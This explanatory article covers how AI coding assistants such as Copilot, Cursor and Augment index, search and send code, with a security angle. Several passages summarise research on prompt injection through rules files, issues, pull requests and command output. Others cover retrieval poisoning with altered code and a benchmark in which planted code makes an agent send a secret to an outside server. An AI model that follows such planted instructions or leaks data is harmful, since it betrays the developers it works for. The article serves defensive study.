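# Security of AI coding assistants that index and search codebases, and the risks of third-party repository content

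## What does a coding assistant read, and where does that material come from?

An AI coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, uses a language model to write code or answer questions about it. The model learns programming in general from its training data, but that data does not normally include a developer's private project. The assistant therefore searches the project's files and copies what it finds into the text it sends to the model. This creates security problems because private code travels to computers outside the developer's control, and text written by strangers can change what the assistant writes or does.

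### Repositories, prompts and agents

Developers keep a project in a repository, which contains the code, other files and each file's revision history, according to GitHub's *Repositories documentation*. GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source repositories. Most repositories need dependencies, which are code by other people that the program needs to run. A developer can install a dependency as a package, using a tool that downloads it into a separate folder, or copy its source files into the repository.

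The prompt is all the text the model receives for one request, and the developer's question is often a small part of it. *Understand context in AI agents*, part of the manual for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, lists seven layers: built-in system instructions, the user's customizations, the current message, the conversation so far, editor information such as the active file, anything the user attached, and the output of tools such as search.

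All of this has to fit into the context window, the most text a model can process in one request, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A large project will not fit, though a small one may. VS Code's *Understand language models* cautions that a bigger window does not guarantee that the model uses every detail correctly, and tokens also cost money. So for each request the assistant selects a small part of the codebase, called the retrieved context.

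Developers see little of this selection. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven major coding assistants and found that all of them gathered context automatically and none let the developer view, limit or log it. At least some products have changed since then. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now has a command that lists the instruction files in a session.

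A coding agent is a coding assistant that can also edit files, run commands and use other tools by itself. Its model only produces text, so to open a file it must write a request for a tool call. The surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the next prompt. VS Code's *Understand AI agents* calls this cycle the agent loop. A single request from the developer can set off many rounds, and text that enters in an early round can affect every later action.

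### A question about refunds

Suppose a developer opens a payment service that charges cards and issues refunds. The team wrote most of the code, but one folder holds a library for communicating with card processors. A former colleague copied it from a public project, along with its README (the introductory page that most projects have) and a file of instructions for AI agents. The developer asks a coding assistant where the code validates refunds.

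A coding assistant has two main ways to search a codebase. Text search finds exact words or patterns, as the command-line tool grep does. Semantic search finds code by meaning, and it needs a codebase index that the assistant has prepared in advance. The index holds chunks of files, such as single functions, and an embedding for each chunk, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search ranks chunks by how close their embeddings are to the embedding of the question. VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* gives the example of a request to add error handling to a payment service. The agent might start with semantic search for payment code, use grep to find existing error-handling patterns, trace where the program calls the payment functions, locate configuration and test files, and then read the relevant files.

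For the refund question, semantic search might return the team's function that compares a refund with the original charge, a test of that function, and a function in the copied library that checks the format of a refund request. A text search for "refund" would return more, including lines from the library's README. Copilot adds every text search match to the context, even if the agent never opens the file, so the outsider's text is in the prompt before the model has judged whether it matters.

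Copying the library made this more likely. Package managers put installed packages in a separate folder, such as node_modules in JavaScript projects, and developers usually list that folder in .gitignore, the file that lists what version control should ignore. Copilot excludes whatever .gitignore lists from its text search and semantic index. A copied library sits among the team's own files, so it isn't excluded. The exclusion is weaker than it may appear, because it doesn't apply to a file the developer has open, and when a text search finds nothing, the agent receives a hint that an exclusion may be the reason.

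Next, the agent reads the most promising files in full. If Claude Code opens a file in the library's folder, it also loads any CLAUDE.md file there, which contains standing instructions for the agent. The prompt now includes an outside author's instructions, even though the question was about the team's refund checks. The final answer may name only the team's function and not mention the library.

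Even when all the editing happens locally, an assistant that uses a hosted model sends a prompt off the machine each round. The prompt contains the question, the matched lines and the files the agent has read. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes two further data flows, what the agent passes to external tools and stored history or memory that can outlast the request.

Indexing can send far more code to a provider than the developer's question concerns. Copilot uses an index on GitHub's servers for repositories hosted there, and GitHub also offers to index workspaces from elsewhere, which requires uploading their files. Augment, another assistant, uploads the codebase to its cloud when the developer opens the workspace, according to Augment's *Index your workspace*. Cursor now searches the developer's files directly and no longer computes or stores embeddings for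 search, according to a company reply in the user forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?* This removes the stored index, but the code that the search finds still has to reach the model.

### Who can write what the assistant reads

Third-party content is anything in the workspace that the developer's own team did not write or review. Some of it comes with the code, and some comes through the project's public page, where outsiders can file an issue (a bug report or a request) or open a pull request (a proposed change with a description). The table sorts the main sources by who wrote them and how they enter the prompt.

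| Source | Who can write to it | How it reaches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned project | Its maintainers, and anyone whose changes they accept | Through search, once the developer opens the folder; its rules files can load automatically |
| Installed package | Its publisher | Usually outside normal search; enters when the agent opens its files or runs a command that prints its text |
| Pull request | On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account | Automatically, where the project runs an AI reviewer; otherwise when someone points an agent at it |
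| Issue or comment | On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account | Automatically, where an agent sorts new issues; otherwise when an agent fetches it |
| Documentation | The maintainers for a README, the site's owner for a web page | When a search matches it or the agent fetches the page |
| Rules file | Whoever can get a change merged; an outside author in a cloned or copied folder | Automatically, at the start of a session or when the agent reads a file nearby |

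Command output is an easily overlooked source of untrusted material. Mistral's *Security*, the French AI company's guidance for its own coding agent, lists it alongside repository files, web pages and reviewers' comments. A test run can print text that came from a package, and the agent will read it like any other result. Connected services add more material, since an agent with access to live outside data reads whatever other people have written there. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) illustrates this with messaging integrations.

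The risk also depends on whose agent reads the material. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that visitors' agents read a README written by the maintainers, while the maintainers' own agents read issues that anyone can write. Those agents often hold credentials for the project, which makes issues and pull requests more attractive to attackers. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for concealed text addressed to AI agents and found 43 attacks, roughly one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a maintainer's own agents. The search covered only text that GitHub does not display, so the count excludes visible attacks. Most agents receive the raw text of an issue, so a maintainer who has read the web page may not have seen everything the agent will read.

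Rules files are the most sensitive source because they exist to give instructions and the assistant doesn't have to search for them. The common format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use. Agents read the nearest such file in the folder tree and try to run any test commands it lists. Under the format's guidance, the user's explicit request overrides the file, but this convention depends on the model's behaviour. Claude Code's manual describes such files as context and "not enforced configuration", and advises developers who need to block an action to use a separate mechanism that works whatever the model does. Claude Code asks for approval before a project's instruction file can import a file from outside the working directory, to guard against what other people commit to a shared project.

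### Instructions and data in one prompt

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write the first prompt of an agent session as a simple formula:

I₀ = P_sys ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

P_sys is the vendor's system prompt, P_sr the rules and similar guidance, P_user the developer's request, and ⊕ means joining one text to the end of another. The agent adds search results and file contents to the sequence as it works. By the end, this single text may contain material written by the vendor, the developer, the developer's colleagues and the author of the copied library.

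Prompt injection happens when a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from the user. The name dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a hostile entry in a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison misleads. Programmers can fix SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so the database never interprets the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

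Model providers try to add a boundary by labelling text with roles, such as user or tool output, and training models to give some roles more authority than others. To test whether these labels work inside the model, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to recognise the role label from the model's internal activity, using identical passages that differed only in their label. They then gave the model text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output. The classifiers mostly classified it as user text, so the style outweighed the label. This fits the conclusion of *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters and role labels are useful practice but do not create a hard security boundary.

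Models do not obey every command they come across. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents that run automatically on pull requests, notes that the leading models increasingly resist commands placed in a pull request's description. But this resistance is only a tendency, so developers cannot rely on it the way database programmers rely on parameterised queries.

Retrieval poisoning means planting content that the assistant will retrieve and that will steer the model's output. The content may be a prompt injection, but it can also be ordinary code. Štorek and colleagues altered shared code without changing how it behaved, and assistants that used it as context suggested insecure code to other developers. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss this attack because the altered code contains none.

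### Code going out, hostile content coming in

Code can leak out through an index, a model request or a stored history, and hostile content can come in through anything the assistant reads. These threats come from different attackers, who start with very different access.

Someone who breaches the assistant's vendor needs no access to the repository and does not have to manipulate a model. What the attacker gains depends on what the vendor stores, which may include embeddings, file names, uploaded source code and records of past requests. A teammate with limited access might use a legitimate account to learn about code that the account cannot open. This is a risk when colleagues share an index, as Cursor's earlier design allowed. Cursor promised in *Semantic & agentic search*, which describes that design, to respect file permissions and share only accessible content.

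Malicious contributors instead send material to the victim's project, and their access varies widely. In *GitInject*, the attacker can only submit material through public channels, such as a pull request or a comment. If a maintainer must approve each run of the agent, the attack can work only if the maintainer approves. Štorek and colleagues assume a contributor who can already commit code. This contributor may also know which assistant the company uses, since organisations tend to settle on a few, and can test the attack on a copy of the same set-up.

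An upstream publisher controls a package or public project that others install or clone. Zhu and colleagues describe how an attacker can gain this position by promoting a malicious repository with fake popularity ratings or by taking over a trusted maintainer's account. The publisher does not know what a given developer will ask or how that developer's machine is configured, but the same planted file reaches everyone who downloads the project.

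Content that a coding assistant reads can also cause it to send data out. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, the planted code is designed to make the agent run a script that sends a secret from the developer's machine to an outside server. Such a leak can happen without a breach of the vendor, even if the vendor stores no code.

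## How is a codebase index built and searched?

An embedding index turns a folder of code into vectors, the lists of numbers that semantic search compares. One of the best-documented examples is the pipeline that Cursor described until mid-2026 and has since withdrawn. GitLab's *Codebase Semantic Indexing* describes the same basic design.

Cursor's pipeline ran in three places. The Cursor client on the developer's machine found and read the files. Cursor's servers made the embeddings and built the prompts. Turbopuffer, a vector database company, stored and searched the embeddings. The table marks where code existed as plaintext (in readable form) outside the developer's machine.

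| Step | Where it happened | Plaintext code outside the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the folder, drop ignored files, hash the rest | Developer's machine | No |
| Upload new and changed files | Network and Cursor's servers | Yes |
| Split files into chunks and embed each chunk | Cursor's servers | Yes, until the embeddings were ready |
| Store each vector with a disguised path and a line range | Turbopuffer, plus a cache of vectors on Amazon's cloud, AWS | No |
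| Embed the question | Cursor's servers | Only code quoted in the question |
| Find the nearest vectors | Turbopuffer | No |
| Read the matching lines | Developer's machine | No |
| Send those lines back and build the prompt | Network and Cursor's servers | Yes |
| Generate the answer | A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Yes |

These steps come from Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese version of the company's security page. Indexing sent Cursor every file the developer had not excluded. Each later request sent only a small selection, but this also went to a model provider. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that relayed part of the traffic, also handled readable code.

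Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* used to list three ways data could leave the machine, starting with indexing. A later version lists two, starting with requests to language models.

### Splitting files into chunks

When a developer opened a folder, the client skipped everything listed in .gitignore and .cursorignore. Neither list includes the copied library in the payment service, so the client would have indexed it.

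Splitting files before embedding them helps because embedding models accept only a limited amount of text. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared embedding search with keyword search on Django, a Python web framework. Embedding search did worse with whole files, because the models cut off long ones, but better with chunks of 1,000 characters.

The simplest way to make chunks is a sliding window, which moves down the file taking fixed-size pieces of text, usually with a few lines of overlap. It works for any language, but it can cut a function in half. *cAST* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the cut separates a function's return statement from the rest of its code. A model that receives only the first half guesses wrongly what the function returns and writes faulty code.

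Their alternative follows the code's syntax. A parser first converts the file into an abstract syntax tree, in which a class contains functions and a function contains statements. The algorithm then works down from the top of the tree:

1. It adds neighbouring parts of the tree to a chunk for as long as they fit within a size limit.
2. When a part would exceed the limit, the algorithm breaks that part into its components and repeats the process on them.
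3. It merges small neighbours, so that a single import line does not become a chunk of its own.

The chunk size limit counts characters other than spaces and line breaks, because two chunks with the same number of lines can hold very different amounts of code. Joining all the chunks reproduces the original file.

Zhang and colleagues compared syntax-based chunks with fixed-size chunks on 300 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. They tried three embedding models for finding the code and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the fix. Claude solved eight more problems with syntax-based chunks when the code was found by two of the embedding models, and one more with the third.

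A larger comparison found less benefit. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) tested four chunking methods in 864 combinations of search method, model and settings. The models had to complete a line of code exactly as the original programmer wrote it. On one set of Python tasks, sliding windows scored 46.2 per cent and cAST 45.9 per cent. Chunks made only from functions scored 42.3 per cent, partly because they left out all code outside functions. On Java, cAST beat sliding windows by about one point. Covering the whole file therefore seems to matter more than cutting it in exactly the right places, at least for completing code with the fairly small models in this test.

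Syntax-based chunking can also fail because a parser cannot process every file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if the indexer then drops the file without a warning, the gap later looks like a failed search. A developer who asks where the code validates refunds might conclude that it doesn't.

Cursor split files into syntactic chunks on its own servers, so the servers needed the plaintext of each file, not just the pieces a search would later return.

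### Comparing a question with the code

An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, and the same model later converts the developer's question. Which vectors count as similar depends on how the company trained the model. Heule, Jia and Jain explain in *Improving agent with semantic search* that Cursor trained its own model on records of coding agents at work. An agent often runs several searches and opens several files before it finds the right code. A language model reviewed each record and ranked content by how much it would have helped at each step. Cursor then trained the embedding model to give similar rankings, so its vectors reflected how useful code had been to an agent as well as what the code resembled.

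Semantic search can find code that shares no words with the question. In an example from Cursor, a question about authentication leads to a file called session.ts, which doesn't contain the word "authentication".

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. For a question q and a chunk c:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

The dot product q · c is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers, and |c| is calculated the same way. The cosine similarity, which is q · c divided by |q||c|, lies between −1 and 1, and 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

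Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question about refunds has the vector q, the team's refund check has a, and the copied library's format check has b:

- q = (1, 2, 2), with length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3
- a = (2, 3, 6), with length √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7
- b = (6, 3, 2), with length √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7

The two similarities are:

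- cos(q, a) = (2 + 6 + 12) / (3 × 7) = 20/21 ≈ 0.95
- cos(q, b) = (6 + 6 + 4) / (3 × 7) = 16/21 ≈ 0.76

The team's function ranks first, but a search normally returns a fixed number of chunks, such as the ten that Wu and colleagues used. If few other chunks score above 0.76, the search also returns the library's function. The formula doesn't account for who wrote the code, so an outsider's chunk is scored by the same rule as the team's.

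Finding the chunks with the highest scores is called nearest-neighbour search. Turbopuffer kept each codebase in a separate collection, so a search covered only that codebase's vectors. It loaded active collections into fast storage and left idle ones in cheaper storage. By its own count, it held more than a trillion entries for Cursor in over 80 million collections.

### From a search result to a prompt

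Turbopuffer stored each vector with a disguised file path and the range of lines that the chunk covered. A search returned the path and line range but no code. The client worked out the real path, read those lines from the developer's disk and sent them to Cursor's servers, which built the prompt and passed it to the model provider. Prompts went through Cursor's servers even when developers supplied their own OpenAI API key.

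This design let Cursor search code that it did not store. Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the English version of the security page, connects the design to Cursor's privacy mode, in which the company promised not to keep raw code for longer than a single request. The design also gave the model the current version of the file, even if the vector came from an older one. But if the user had added lines near the top of the file since the last index update, the stored line range could point to the wrong place.

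Cursor's accounts of this step did not quite agree. A copy of its documentation from 26 June 2026, preserved by Tech Dev Notes, mentions encrypted code chunks that the client decrypts during a search. Taken literally, this would mean that Cursor held an encrypted copy of the code. The security page describes only vectors, disguised paths and line ranges, and the client reads the text locally. In the June documentation, Cursor also promises not to store source code, which fits the security page better.

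Putting more chunks in the prompt than the question strictly needs can improve completions. When Wu and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the share of exact completions rose by up to 4.2 percentage points. Changing the search method moved it by only about one point on the same tasks. A designer who follows this result will include lower-ranked chunks, so more code will leave the machine and more third-party content can reach the model.

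### Finding the files that changed

Developers edit code all day, so an index soon goes out of date. Uploading the whole project again after each edit would be slow and expose all the code each time. Cursor used a Merkle tree to find which files changed.

The tree consists of hashes. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from some content, and in practice any change to the content produces a different hash. Each file has a hash, and each folder has a hash calculated from the hashes of the items inside it. With H as the hash function, a project of four files might look like this:

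```
project/           R = H(P, L)
├── payments/      P = H(a, b)
│   ├── refund.py      a
│   └── charge.py      b
└── cardlib/       L = H(c, d)
    ├── client.py      c
    └── README.md      d
```

The client and the server each hold a copy of these hashes. Suppose the developer edits refund.py. Its hash a changes, which changes P, which changes R. The other four hashes stay the same. At the next update:

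1. The client and server compare R. The values differ, so something in the project has changed.
2. They compare P and L. L matches, so they skip everything in the library's folder.
3. P differs, so they compare a and b. Only a differs, and the client uploads refund.py.

The tree saves no comparisons with four files, since this takes five and a plain list would take four, but it helps with larger codebases. Stribling calculates in *Securely indexing large codebases* that the file names and hashes for 50,000 files take up about 3.2 MB, or 64 bytes per file. Without a tree, the client would have to transfer all of them at every update. With an update every ten minutes, that would be roughly 150 MB over an eight-hour day, not counting any code. With the tree, the client needs to exchange hashes only for the branches that differ.

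The same comparison handles new and deleted files. The client uploads any file that has no entry on the server, and the server deletes the entry for any file that is no longer on the client. Updates never alter the developer's own files. The interval between checks is ten minutes according to the security page and five minutes according to the June 2026 documentation.

To save work on the server, Cursor also cached embeddings, using the hash of each chunk as the key. If refund.py contains ten functions and the developer changes one, the server can split the file again, find nine of the embeddings in the cache and calculate only the tenth. The cache also sped up indexing when a colleague opened the same code.

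The cache saved computing time but did not reduce how much code was exposed, because the client still uploaded all of refund.py. Some uploads failed when the service was busy, so the client might send the same file several times before the index was complete.

### An index for text search

Text search doesn't need an index. Grep and its faster successor, ripgrep, can read every file and look for a match. This works well on small projects, but Marti reports in *Fast regex search* that Cursor's engineers routinely saw searches take more than 15 seconds on very large projects. An agent may run many searches for one request, so the delays add up.

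A text index reduces the number of files a search must read. The classic version breaks every file into trigrams, which are overlapping groups of three characters. The word "refund" contains four: ref, efu, fun and und. For each trigram, the index lists the files that contain it. To search for "refund", the program fetches the four lists and keeps the files that appear in all of them.

Those files are only candidates. A file with the words "prefer", "useful", "function" and "under" contains all four trigrams of "refund" but may not contain the word itself. The program therefore opens each candidate and checks its text, so the final results are exact.

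Indexing groups of three characters is a compromise between the number of entries and the length of each entry's file list. Groups of two would produce at most about 64,000 entries, each with a very long list of files, while groups of four would shorten the lists but produce billions of entries. The general method dates from 1993, and many programmers know it from *Regular Expression Article #4*, Cox's (2012) account of Google's code search engine.

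Agents often search with regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many different strings. The index handles these by extracting the fixed parts:

- The pattern `refund.*failed` matches "refund" followed later on the same line by "failed". The program looks for files with the trigrams of both words, and the final check confirms their order.
- The pattern `refund|chargeback` matches either word. The program accepts files that have all the trigrams of one word or all those of the other.
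- Where a pattern allows almost any character, the program ignores that part and relies on the rest.

Cursor's current search tool, Instant Grep, builds on a variant called sparse n-grams, in which the groups of characters vary in length. The indexer gives each pair of neighbouring characters a weight, which is high for pairs that are rare in source code. A group begins and ends with pairs that outweigh every pair between them. The index stores all such groups, but a search needs only the few that cover the search text. Because those groups tend to be rare, the program consults fewer lists and opens fewer files.

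Marti writes that Instant Grep keeps its index on the developer's machine partly because the final check needs the text of the files. Searching on a server would require either a full copy of the code there or repeated exchanges with the client. Marti adds that local searches avoid network delays and many of the privacy concerns about storing code on a server.

An up-to-date index matters more for text search than for embeddings. A small edit barely changes a chunk's vector, so a slightly old embedding still leads to the right area. But if a text search fails to find a function that an agent has just written, the agent may waste many steps looking elsewhere. Instant Grep starts from a commit, a saved version of the project in the version control system Git, and layers later edits on top. Cursor staff say in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?* that the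 index sits inside the project's Git folder and takes up about half as much space as the source code, and that Cursor falls back on ripgrep in a project without Git.

With a local text index, none of the indexing steps exposes plaintext outside the machine.

### Combining and re-ranking results

An agent can use semantic search and text search one after the other, as in VS Code's payment example. Hybrid search instead runs both methods on the same query and merges the results. The text half usually ranks results with BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to shared words if they are rare. BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them together would make little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each chunk's position in the two lists. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a study of models that restore meaningful names to obscured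 code, uses this version:

score(c) = 1 / (60 + rank in BM25 list) + 1 / (60 + rank in embedding list)

A list that doesn't include the chunk adds nothing to its score. A chunk ranked second on both lists scores 1/62 + 1/62 ≈ 0.0323. A chunk ranked first on one list and fifth on the other scores 1/61 + 1/65 ≈ 0.0318, so the chunk that both methods rank highly places slightly higher.

Xue and colleagues tested how well these methods could use a description of a real code change to find the files it had edited. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right files appear near the top of the first ten results.

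| Method | 604 development queries | 539 held-out queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 over whole files | 0.507 | 0.432 |
| Embeddings | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| Fusion of embeddings and BM25 | 0.609 | 0.551 |
| BM25 with search terms written by a language model | 0.625 | 0.534 |
| Fusion of embeddings and BM25 with those terms | 0.638 | 0.578 |

The held-out queries are the better test because the researchers settled the methods before using those queries. Fusion still beat embeddings on them, but by much less. The way correct files are counted also differs slightly between the two columns, so only scores within the same column can be compared reliably.

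BM25 did better than embeddings on nearly a quarter of the queries in two of the main sets. None of the classifiers and language models tested was clearly better than chance at predicting which queries those would be, which is a practical reason to run both searches every time.

Much of the advantage of embeddings came from queries that lacked the names used in the code. When a language model suggested likely names from the query, BM25 performed as well as embeddings. A coding agent does something similar when it generates and tries several search terms. In a separate test on 96 tasks, an agent found the right files about equally often with grep, a text index or an embedding index.

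Embeddings did better in Cursor's own measurements. Heule and colleagues found that adding semantic search to grep made agents' answers to questions about code 12.5 per cent more accurate on average, using a test set that Cursor had built. In a trial with real users, the amount of agent-written code that stayed in the project rose by only 0.3 per cent, or 2.6 per cent in projects with at least 1,000 files. The effect was smaller partly because many requests in that trial did not need a search.

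Some systems add a re-ranking stage. *SPENCER* (2025) describes a system that first sorts all the code by cosine similarity. A second model, called a cross-encoder, then reads the question together with each of the top results and gives each pair a new score. This can be more precise, because an embedding model converts the chunk into numbers without knowing the question. But the cross-encoder must run once for each candidate, so it is practical only for a short list.

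The evidence for re-ranking is mixed. In *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026), re-ranking improved on fusion for finding whole repositories of scientific software. Xue and colleagues found the opposite on their development queries, where re-ranking scored 0.574 and simple fusion scored 0.609. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) tested four existing re-rankers on results from a strong embedding model, and none improved searches that used a written description to find code. A re-ranker trained specifically for the benchmark did help.

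Re-ranking with a cross-encoder requires every candidate's text, whereas a vector database can compare embeddings without holding any code. If the cross-encoder runs on the provider's servers, the client must send the text of all candidates there, including those that never reach the final prompt.

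## Which assistants still keep an index, and what do the others use?

By late 2026, the makers of coding assistants disagreed about whether an index of embeddings was worth keeping. GitHub extended semantic search to more projects and agents that year, while Cursor withdrew it. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were built around the simpler method, in which the agent runs text searches and opens files. The choice determines whether a company holds vectors for a whole codebase or handles only the code each request needs.

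### Assistants that keep a semantic index

GitHub indexes a repository automatically when someone starts a Copilot Chat conversation about it. GitHub says indexing a large repository for the first time can take up to 60 seconds, and later updates usually finish within seconds of a new conversation starting. Copilot's cloud agent uses the same index.

In May 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that semantic indexing now worked in all VS Code workspaces. Indexing a local folder, or a project on a host other than GitHub or Azure DevOps (Microsoft's hosting service), requires uploading the files to GitHub. Companies on Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans have to opt in, and a workspace setting can block the upload. Without the upload, an agent can still use text search.

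VS Code used to show whether an index was local or remote. According to the *Visual Studio Code 1.114* release notes, it now shows only whether a codebase has a semantic index, although parts of that index may still be on the user's machine. In Visual Studio, by contrast, Microsoft says Copilot builds a local index for code that is on neither GitHub nor Azure DevOps. A company that uses both editors therefore cannot assume that Copilot's data flow is the same in each.

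Augment uploads every file in the workspace that the ignore files don't exclude, and it stores the code itself as well as the embeddings. Augment's *A real-time index for your codebase* (2025) explains that the company runs its own embedding models and search on Google Cloud. The company avoids outside embedding services partly because researchers have reconstructed text from embeddings. Each developer has a separate index because two colleagues may be working on different branches (parallel versions of the project).

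GitLab builds its index the first time someone runs a semantic search on a project. Most installations, including many that companies run on their own servers, use a Google model for the embeddings, according to GitLab's *Semantic Code Search*. Code on those companies' servers can therefore still go to Google. Only companies that also host the models for GitLab Duo, GitLab's AI assistant, choose their own embedding model.

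JetBrains, which makes programming editors, keeps organisations' indexes on a server by default. For individual users, it stores the indexes of small repositories on their own machines. The data company Snowflake added semantic search to its desktop coding tool in 2026 and asks for consent in each workspace, according to its *Cortex Code Desktop v1.18.0 release notes*.

| Assistant | What it indexes | Where the index is and who computes embeddings | What users can control |
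|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Repositories on GitHub and Azure DevOps; other workspaces by upload | Remote servers, possibly with parts on the user's machine; Copilot's service computes embeddings | Whether to allow uploads from other hosts; which files to exclude |
| Augment | All workspace files except ignored ones | Augment's systems on Google Cloud, using its own models | Which files to exclude |
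| GitLab Duo | A project, from its first semantic search | GitLab's server side; a Google model, or one the company hosts | The embedding model, for companies that host their own |
| JetBrains Context | Repositories the user chooses to index | A JetBrains server; small individual repositories stay local | A command deletes the index |
| Snowflake Cortex Code Desktop | Workspaces where the user consents | Snowflake's Cortex service computes embeddings | Consent for each workspace |
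| Cursor | Text of files that Git tracks | The developer's machine; no embeddings | A setting turns the index off |

### How Cursor dropped its semantic index

In November 2025, Heule and colleagues called semantic search "currently necessary" for the best results. They reported an average accuracy gain of 12.5 per cent, with gains of 6.5 to 23.5 per cent depending on the model. In January 2026, Stribling repeated the average and described semantic search as one of the biggest drivers of agent performance. Even when introducing Instant Grep, Marti expected Cursor to keep improving its semantic indexes.

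By July, some agents were no longer using their indexes. A user with a project of about 250 files noticed that Cursor reported the code as fully indexed, but the agent only ran grep and opened files. In *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a staff member replied that newer models, such as Cursor's own Composer 2.5, were tuned for that kind of search, but maintained that the index still helped with retrieval.

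Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, records that on 8 July the company removed semantic search from the list of things its agent could do. Cursor also deleted the section on indexing and embeddings from its data governance page.

The program itself changed at version 3.12. A user reported in August that version 3.11 indexed a test folder completely and that the next three versions did not. Staff confirmed in the thread *Codebase Indexing not working in v 3.12 onwards* that this was intended. The user could not find a release note announcing the change and asked for one, but nobody in the thread supplied it.

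Cursor staff explained the change in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, saying that models had become so good at text search that the separate semantic search no longer helped much. An agent can try several terms at once, list folders and read files to narrow the search, so it does not have to guess the one right word. Staff said that testing supported this but gave no figures to compare with the earlier 12.5 per cent.

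Some users disagreed. One gave the example of asking where an online shop's code handles shipping updates, without knowing that the relevant code used the name ShippedProcessor. Text search requires a word to search for. An agent can guess one, but each guess takes time, and guesses fail more often in projects with inconsistent names.

Users also lost the old system's list of every file it had indexed, which some developers used to confirm that their ignore files worked. Cursor now marks ignored files in its file explorer instead.

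### The embeddings already on Cursor's servers

Cursor's public statements do not make clear what happened to the embeddings it had already stored. In *Delete index button disappeared*, a user asked in late July where the control for deleting an index had gone. Staff answered that Cursor no longer computed or stored embeddings, so there was "basically nothing" to delete. In the same reply, they asked whether the user wanted to remove previously uploaded data and offered to help. The user only wanted to keep large files out of the agent's context, so the old data was not discussed further.

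Before the withdrawal, Cursor deleted an indexed codebase after six weeks of inactivity. Users could delete it sooner with a button in the settings, until Cursor removed the button. They could also delete their account, which staff suggested in *Has anybody had to try to cleanup after having privacy mode disabled?*, with full removal within 30 days. If Cursor kept applying the six-week rule, an index last used on 5 August would have expired on 16 September. But version 3.11 was still running the indexing process in August, and staff did not make clear whether the servers kept the results.

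On 29 August, Cursor removed the mention of indexed codebases from its documentation on automatic expiry, according to Tech Dev Notes. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, noted in *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* that Cursor had also removed two statements from its data-use page. The first was that plaintext code ceased to exist after each indexing request, and the second was that Cursor might store embeddings, hashes and file names. ConductAtlas rated the edit as bad for users because they lost a written assurance.

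A more innocent explanation is that the sentences described a feature that no longer existed. Their removal is not evidence that Cursor kept anything. But former users can no longer look up the deletion rule there, and a company that needs to know would have to ask Cursor for written confirmation.

### What Instant Grep keeps on disk

Instant Grep's index consists of two files in the project's Git folder. One is a table of hashes of character groups, and the other lists the files that contain each group. Git doesn't upload either file with the project, and deleting the folder that holds them deletes the index. The index adds little exposure because the source code and its history are in the same place, so someone who can read the index can normally read the code too.

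Cursor builds the index only from files that Git tracks, which keeps out whatever .gitignore excludes. It applies .cursorignore later, when the agent searches. A file that .cursorignore excludes can therefore be in the index on the developer's disk, but it won't appear in the search results.

The index has had bugs that hid files from the agent. *Index Repositories for Instant Grep is broken*, a report by potrebic, describes a fault in which a search could return nothing and the agent did not then search the files directly. Another bug, described in *Index Repositories for Instant Grep*, was still open in October 2026. With the index on, developers cannot use .cursorignore, as they normally can, to let the agent read a file that .gitignore excludes, such as private design notes. Staff advised turning off the index or opening the folder separately. Neither bug exposes code, but an agent that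 gets an empty result may treat existing code as missing and write it again.

### Searching by meaning or by wording

If the team in the refund example had named its check `verify_reversal`, semantic search could still connect the function with a question about refunds. An agent using text search would find it only by searching for "reversal" or by coming across the function while reading nearby files.

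Augment argues that embeddings are useful for more than matching synonyms. Code that uses a function may look nothing like the function's definition, and documentation may not resemble the code it describes. General-purpose embedding models can miss these connections, so Augment trained its own to find helpful code rather than merely similar code. It also found that general-purpose models got worse as codebases grew, because larger codebases contain more irrelevant code.

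Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor and the coding agent Devin, argues against embeddings in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*. It says that embedding search can be inaccurate when the answer requires following the program through several files, and that an agent may give irrelevant results too much weight. But searching with a large model is slow. Cognition's agents often spent more than 60 per cent of their first turn finding context, so the company trained faster models to do the searching.

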